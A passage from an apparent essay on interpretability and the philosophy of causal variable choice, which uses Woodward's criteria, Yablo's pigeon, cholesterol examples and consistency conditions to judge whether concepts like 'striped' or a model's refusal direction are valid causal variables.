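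They argue that success in practice does not make these questions unnecessary. Success on a test task supports a claim about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail elsewhere. But how much a researcher needs to identify depends on the purpose. Classifying inputs with a linear classifier requires recovering the variables only up to a reversible linear mixture. Steering may require only the subspace that a group of related concepts shares. Editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual variables.

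Suppose the concept "striped" has passed every test. A probe detects it in new images, changing the background doesn't affect its score, and removing it changes the network's answers as expected. Swaps along its direction also have the effects predicted by an algorithm that combines "striped" with "horse-shaped" to give "zebra", even for kinds of images not used in the search. This is strong evidence that "striped" belongs in a correct description of the network at that layer, for the images and interventions tested.

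The same evidence may support "has parallel edges with high contrast" just as well as "striped". Images of faint stripes could separate the two descriptions, because they are striped but have little contrast. If the network responds to faint stripes as it does to bold ones, the high-contrast description is wrong, and if it doesn't respond to them, "striped" is too broad. Until someone runs such a test, the researcher is choosing between the two names without evidence that favors either. More tests of this kind cannot settle the choice between rivals like x + y and y + z in the adding network, because both agree with the network on every input and every matching swap.

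## Criteria for choosing the right variable

Choosing between "striped" and "has parallel edges with high contrast" is a case of what philosophers of science call the *problem of variable choice*. Researchers have to decide which quantities to include before they can test what causes what. Two careful researchers who start from different quantities can reach different conclusions about the same system.

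### Woodward's criteria

The philosopher James Woodward set out the problem in "The Problem of Variable Choice" (2016). He takes an *interventionist* view of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, intervening on X alone would change Y. Dong's "Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice" (2022) gives three conditions for an ideal intervention: it overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to Y's other causes.

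Setting a network's score to a chosen value usually meets the first and third conditions but often fails the second. In the two-number network, for example, removing the "b" direction was not an ideal intervention on b, because it also changed a.

Woodward judges variables by how well they serve a researcher's goal, so explaining causes may require different variables from prediction alone. Once the researcher has chosen a goal, facts about the system determine which variables serve it. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists the seven criteria that Woodward proposes for causal explanation. The table pairs each with a simple example. Some examples use LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it, and treat total cholesterol as their sum.

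| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| It is clear what changing the variable would involve | "Heat the room to 20 degrees" is clear. "Change this person's race" is not, because people disagree about what race consists of. |
| Changing it has unambiguous effects | Raising LDL makes heart disease more likely. Raising total cholesterol may or may not. |
| It can change independently of the other variables | The total cannot change while LDL and HDL stay the same, so all three should not be in one model. |
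| It satisfies the *causal Markov condition*: someone who knows a variable's direct causes learns nothing more about it from variables that are not its effects | Rain wets both the road and the lawn. Someone who knows that it rained learns nothing more about the lawn from the wet road. |
| Its relationships are close to deterministic | A drug's dose per kilogram of body weight may predict its effect more exactly than the dose alone. |
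| Its relationships hold in many background conditions | Hemlock poisons nearly everyone. Peanuts are dangerous only to people with an allergy. |
| The model shows the dependencies that exist | A single "intelligence" variable would hide the effect of a drug that improved memory but not vocabulary. |

These criteria are rules of thumb and can conflict. For example, the exact activation of a whole layer determines a network's output, so no variable does better on the determinism criterion. But a new input will almost never produce the same activation, so a list of exact activations and their outputs is useless for predicting new cases.

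### The pigeon and the paint chip

*Proportionality* concerns how much detail a cause should include. Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in 1992 with the example of a pigeon, Sophie, that has learned to peck only at red things. Sophie pecks at a scarlet paint chip, and Yablo asks whether she pecked because it was scarlet or because it was red.

McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* compares two color variables. One has the values "red" and "not red", and the other lists every shade. Both are causes in the interventionist sense, since some change in either one changes whether Sophie, a pigeon, pecks. But only the first is proportional to pecking, because every change in it affects whether she pecks, while many changes in the second, such as from taupe to cyan, do not.

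Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that a poor variable can pass this test. A variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan" is just as proportional as one whose values are "red" and "not red", because every change in it also changes whether Sophie pecks.

McDonald replies that a variable's values must cover all the relevant possibilities. An ordinary paint chip could be beige or olive green, so a variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" is inadequate. It would be a good variable if the chip came from a factory that made only scarlet and cyan chips.

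The usual examples for fitting a refusal direction are like this factory, because they leave out harmful requests that the model answers.

Franklin-Hall also argues that if interventionism favours general explanations at all, it favours ones so general that they are almost empty. Suppose Sophie also pecks at grain. "A red chip or grain" then covers her pecking better than "a red chip" does. Adding every other trigger gives "whatever makes Sophie peck", which is perfectly proportional but explains nothing.

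McDonald's partial answer is that things that could occur together belong in separate variables. A red chip and some grain could both be in front of Sophie, so they should not share a variable. Likewise, a request can be both harmful and incomplete, which favours separate variables for harm and missing information. But the objection still applies to a refusal direction that researchers find by searching for anything that makes a model refuse. Unless they can also identify the direction another way, calling it the cause of refusal adds little.

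### Two ways to change cholesterol

Proportionality compares the values of a variable with one another. A variable can also fail because a single value covers several situations. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) calls a manipulation *ambiguous* when setting a variable to some value does not determine the values of the underlying causes. The paper illustrates this with invented risks of heart disease.

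| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, a treatment could bring total cholesterol to medium with high HDL and low LDL, where the risk is 10%, or with low HDL and high LDL, where it is 80%. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which puts the risk in the untreated population at about 48%, so setting the total to medium could help or harm.

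Observing untreated people doesn't resolve this. Of those with a medium total, 61% have heart disease, but that figure averages over two very different groups. A randomised trial of one treatment would also mislead, because it would give one clear result and no sign that a different treatment could give the opposite result.

In the second version, the risk at a medium total is 30% however that total is reached, so total cholesterol is a good variable for heart disease. It can still be a bad variable for another disease. Spirtes and Scheines include one that affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so setting the total to medium could produce either rate.

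Ordinary data can show signs of this problem. In the first version, among people with a medium total, heart disease affects 36% of those who have the other disease and 77% of those who don't. The other disease is only a sign of high HDL, which the total hides, and does not itself protect against heart disease. In the second version, both figures are 30%. A gap like the first one violates the causal Markov condition, although an unmeasured common cause could also produce it.

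Choosing the wrong variable can make a causal model invalid, not just get an effect's size wrong. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a case in which total cholesterol and heart disease are correlated, but neither a model in which total cholesterol causes the disease nor one in which the disease causes total cholesterol is valid.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) shows that setting a total has a definite result if we specify which component may change. Suppose someone has a total cholesterol of 200, made up of 130 LDL, 50 HDL and 20 of a third kind. Raising the total to 240 is ambiguous because any of the three could change. If HDL and the third kind stay fixed, LDL must rise to 170.

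### A formal test of consistency

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) gives a precise condition for when a coarse model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. Here X stands for the detailed variables (HDL, LDL and heart disease) and Y for the coarse ones (total cholesterol and heart disease).

1. A function τ turns each detailed state into a coarse one. Here it adds HDL and LDL and leaves heart disease as it is.
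2. A function ω turns each detailed intervention i into a coarse one. For example, "set HDL high and LDL low" becomes "set the total to medium".
3. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every i, the distribution of τ(X) after i equals the distribution of Y after ω(i).

If two detailed interventions correspond to the same coarse one, the coarse model gives a single prediction for both, so step 3 requires both to have the same effect. In the first version of the cholesterol example, one intervention gives a risk of 10% and the other 80%, so the condition fails.

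The function ω must also preserve the order of interventions. Suppose X₁ is 1 unless a researcher changes it, and the coarse variable is X₁ + X₂. Setting X₂ to 0 corresponds to setting the sum to 1. If the researcher also sets X₁ to 0, this corresponds to setting the sum to 0, which contradicts having set it to 1.

In the two-number network, the consistency condition detects the problem that decoding, steering and removal all missed. The score was 0.67a + 0.74b, and the output was 3a. A researcher can set the score to 1 with a = 1.49 and b = 0, or with a = 0 and b = 1.35. The output is about 4.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the score is not a consistent variable for the output.

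Rubenstein and colleagues emphasise that the difficulty of the test depends on which interventions it includes. If it includes every possible edit to a layer, nearly every direction will fail, because an edit can keep the score fixed while changing something else that matters, such as the topic. Researchers therefore have to specify which edits count as changing only this variable. If they include only one kind of edit, such as adding the same vector at different strengths, the direction passes automatically, because there is only one way to get from a given activation to each score.

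The forum post *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* is largely right that defining variables is a subjective step, which comes before causal inference and which mathematics cannot provide. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no rule for choosing among all the exact transformations of a model, and they say that there is no such thing as a "correct" model. But the post goes too far in arguing that the choice cannot be validated either, because once someone proposes total cholesterol and lists the available diets, an experiment can show that it is a bad variable for heart disease.

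### Refusal as a worked case

Suppose a chat model computes a harm score h and a missing-information score m, and refuses when their sum r is above 1. It calls the request dangerous if h is larger and unclear if m is larger. When both scores start at 0, raising either one to 1.5 has the same effect on r and makes the model refuse, but the reason it gives depends on which score was raised. Changing r therefore has a consistent effect on whether the model refuses but an ambiguous effect on the reason it gives. Similarly, in the second version of the cholesterol example, total cholesterol is the right variable for heart disease but the wrong one for the other disease.

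Joad and colleagues found something similar in Gemma. At suitable strengths, the "crime" and "person" directions led to similar refusal rates but different explanations. This shows only that some pair of strengths gives similar refusal rates, not that a refusal variable is consistent, since the two directions may have made the model refuse different prompts.

To properly test a candidate refusal score at a later layer, researchers could scale several steering directions until each raises the score by the same amount. If the score is the right variable for refusing, the model should refuse the same prompts whichever direction is used. The test should also include rewording the requests, because a variable could be consistent under steering but inconsistent under the changes that occur in normal use.

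A researcher who wants to explain the wording of refusals would have to replace r with h and m. Dong points out that a variable like r has to be replaced entirely, because changing r while holding h fixed just means changing m, which is already one of the components. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, so a company that only wants to count refusals may reasonably prefer r. Dong thinks that a moderate amount of ambiguity is often acceptable.

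Dong also notes that a variable's effect can differ between settings. More diverse ecosystems tend to be more stable, but two habitats with equal diversity can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Diversity may still be a well-defined cause of stability among habitats with similar interactions. Similarly, a refusal direction might be a good variable only in one model or for one type of request, and researchers would need to state that limit.

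The other problem is that people disagree about what the concept means. People who think of race as ancestry and people who think of it as social position will mean different things by changing it. The problem is milder for "refusal", where people can disagree about whether clarifying questions count. If they count, raising m makes the model refuse, but if they don't, raising m may only make the model ask for details, and r would no longer be consistent even for whether the model refuses.

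### Three standards for a good variable

So far, we have judged variables by whether they support correct causal claims. People also disagree about what makes a variable the right one, and there are at least three possible standards.

On the **realist** view, a system has natural divisions, and good variables match them. Rice discusses a version from the philosophers David Lewis and Theodore Sider, in which the natural properties are those that would appear in a final physics. Nobody has a final physics, but researchers do have a complete low-level description of a neural network in its weights and activations. That description hasn't settled which concepts the network uses, because researchers want a higher-level description.

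Robert Batterman's version, which Rice also discusses, looks for natural variables at intermediate scales. It relies on the fluctuation–dissipation theorem in physics, under which a system with many particles returns to equilibrium after a small outside push in the same way as it does after its own random fluctuations. Batterman argues that the intermediate structures that govern this return are real features of the world. No comparable theorem covers trained networks in general, and their response to steering can be a poor guide to their normal behaviour.

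Rice argues that scientists mostly choose variables for **pragmatic** reasons, under a "tyranny of availability". They need quantities that existing techniques can handle, that they can compare with existing data, and that their computers can process in a reasonable time. In one of Rice's examples, researchers modelling how chronic wasting disease spreads among mule deer divided the land into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the available measurements came at that scale. Their choice isn't evidence that deer habitat naturally divides into blocks of that size. They also averaged over small differences in terrain, which cut the time for simulating one year from 45 hours to 3.85 seconds.

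Rice concludes that scientists should usually claim only that their variables are the best of those they could work with. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. They often study single directions because linear methods are fast and well understood, and they test concepts for which someone has labelled examples. A successful "striped" direction may therefore be only the best candidate these tools can find.

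In psychometrics, a *variable* is something researchers can measure or manipulate, and a *construct* is a concept that explains why variables are related. A refusal score, a classifier's label and an annotator's judgement are variables, and refusal is the construct that is supposed to connect them. *Distinguishing Constructs from Variables in Designing Research* (2020) argues that research progresses through constructs as well as variables. A construct gains support gradually, from convergent and discriminant evidence and from correct predictions. It doesn't have to correspond to one place or direction in the system.

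### Cognitive ontology and the limits of agreement

Neuroscientists have had a similar debate about *cognitive ontology*, the list of mental abilities that they try to locate in the brain. The list comes largely from psychology and everyday language. Woodward describes the debate as one about variable choice, and notes a common suspicion that the current list is unprincipled and often hinders causal understanding.

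In 2010, Lenartowicz and colleagues tested the part of the list that psychologists group together as "cognitive control". They trained classifiers on results from many brain-imaging studies, and the classifiers could distinguish some of these abilities but not others. The successes show only that those abilities can be decoded from the imaging results. A realist might conclude that the abilities the classifiers confused are not separate parts of the mind. A pragmatist might say that brain imaging is too coarse to separate them, since each point in an image averages over many neurons. A psychometrician would want to know whether people who do well on tests of one ability also do well on tests of the other, and whether the two predict different things in daily life.

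The standards also lead to different conclusions about the usual refusal direction. On the pragmatic standard, it is a good variable for controlling refusals because it takes little compute to find and works in many models. A realist would reject it if harm and refusal are separate inside the model, since the direction mixes the two. On the psychometric standard, it may measure something, but the name "refusal" is wrong until evidence shows that it does not respond to harm alone.

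The realist and psychometric standards also disagree when a model has several mechanisms for refusing and no single variable that controls them all. A realist would then say that refusal is something the model does, not a variable inside it. The psychometric standard could still support refusal as a construct if the different kinds of refusal rise and fall together across models or predict the same further behaviour. Some psychologists similarly accept general intelligence without expecting to find it in one part of the brain.

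The disagreement reverses for concepts without names. Suppose AlphaZero's choice of moves depends on the direction behind the puzzling bishop retreat. A realist can accept that direction as a variable immediately. Under the psychometric standard, there is little to test until someone says what the concept should and should not predict. Under the pragmatic standard, the direction's value depends on what people can do with it, and a grandmaster may be able to learn from it even if it has no name.

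The network that adds x, y and z in one step computes no intermediate sum, but only a realist has a reason to reject both x + y and y + z as intermediate variables. The pragmatic standard allows whichever is more convenient, and psychometric evidence supports both equally.
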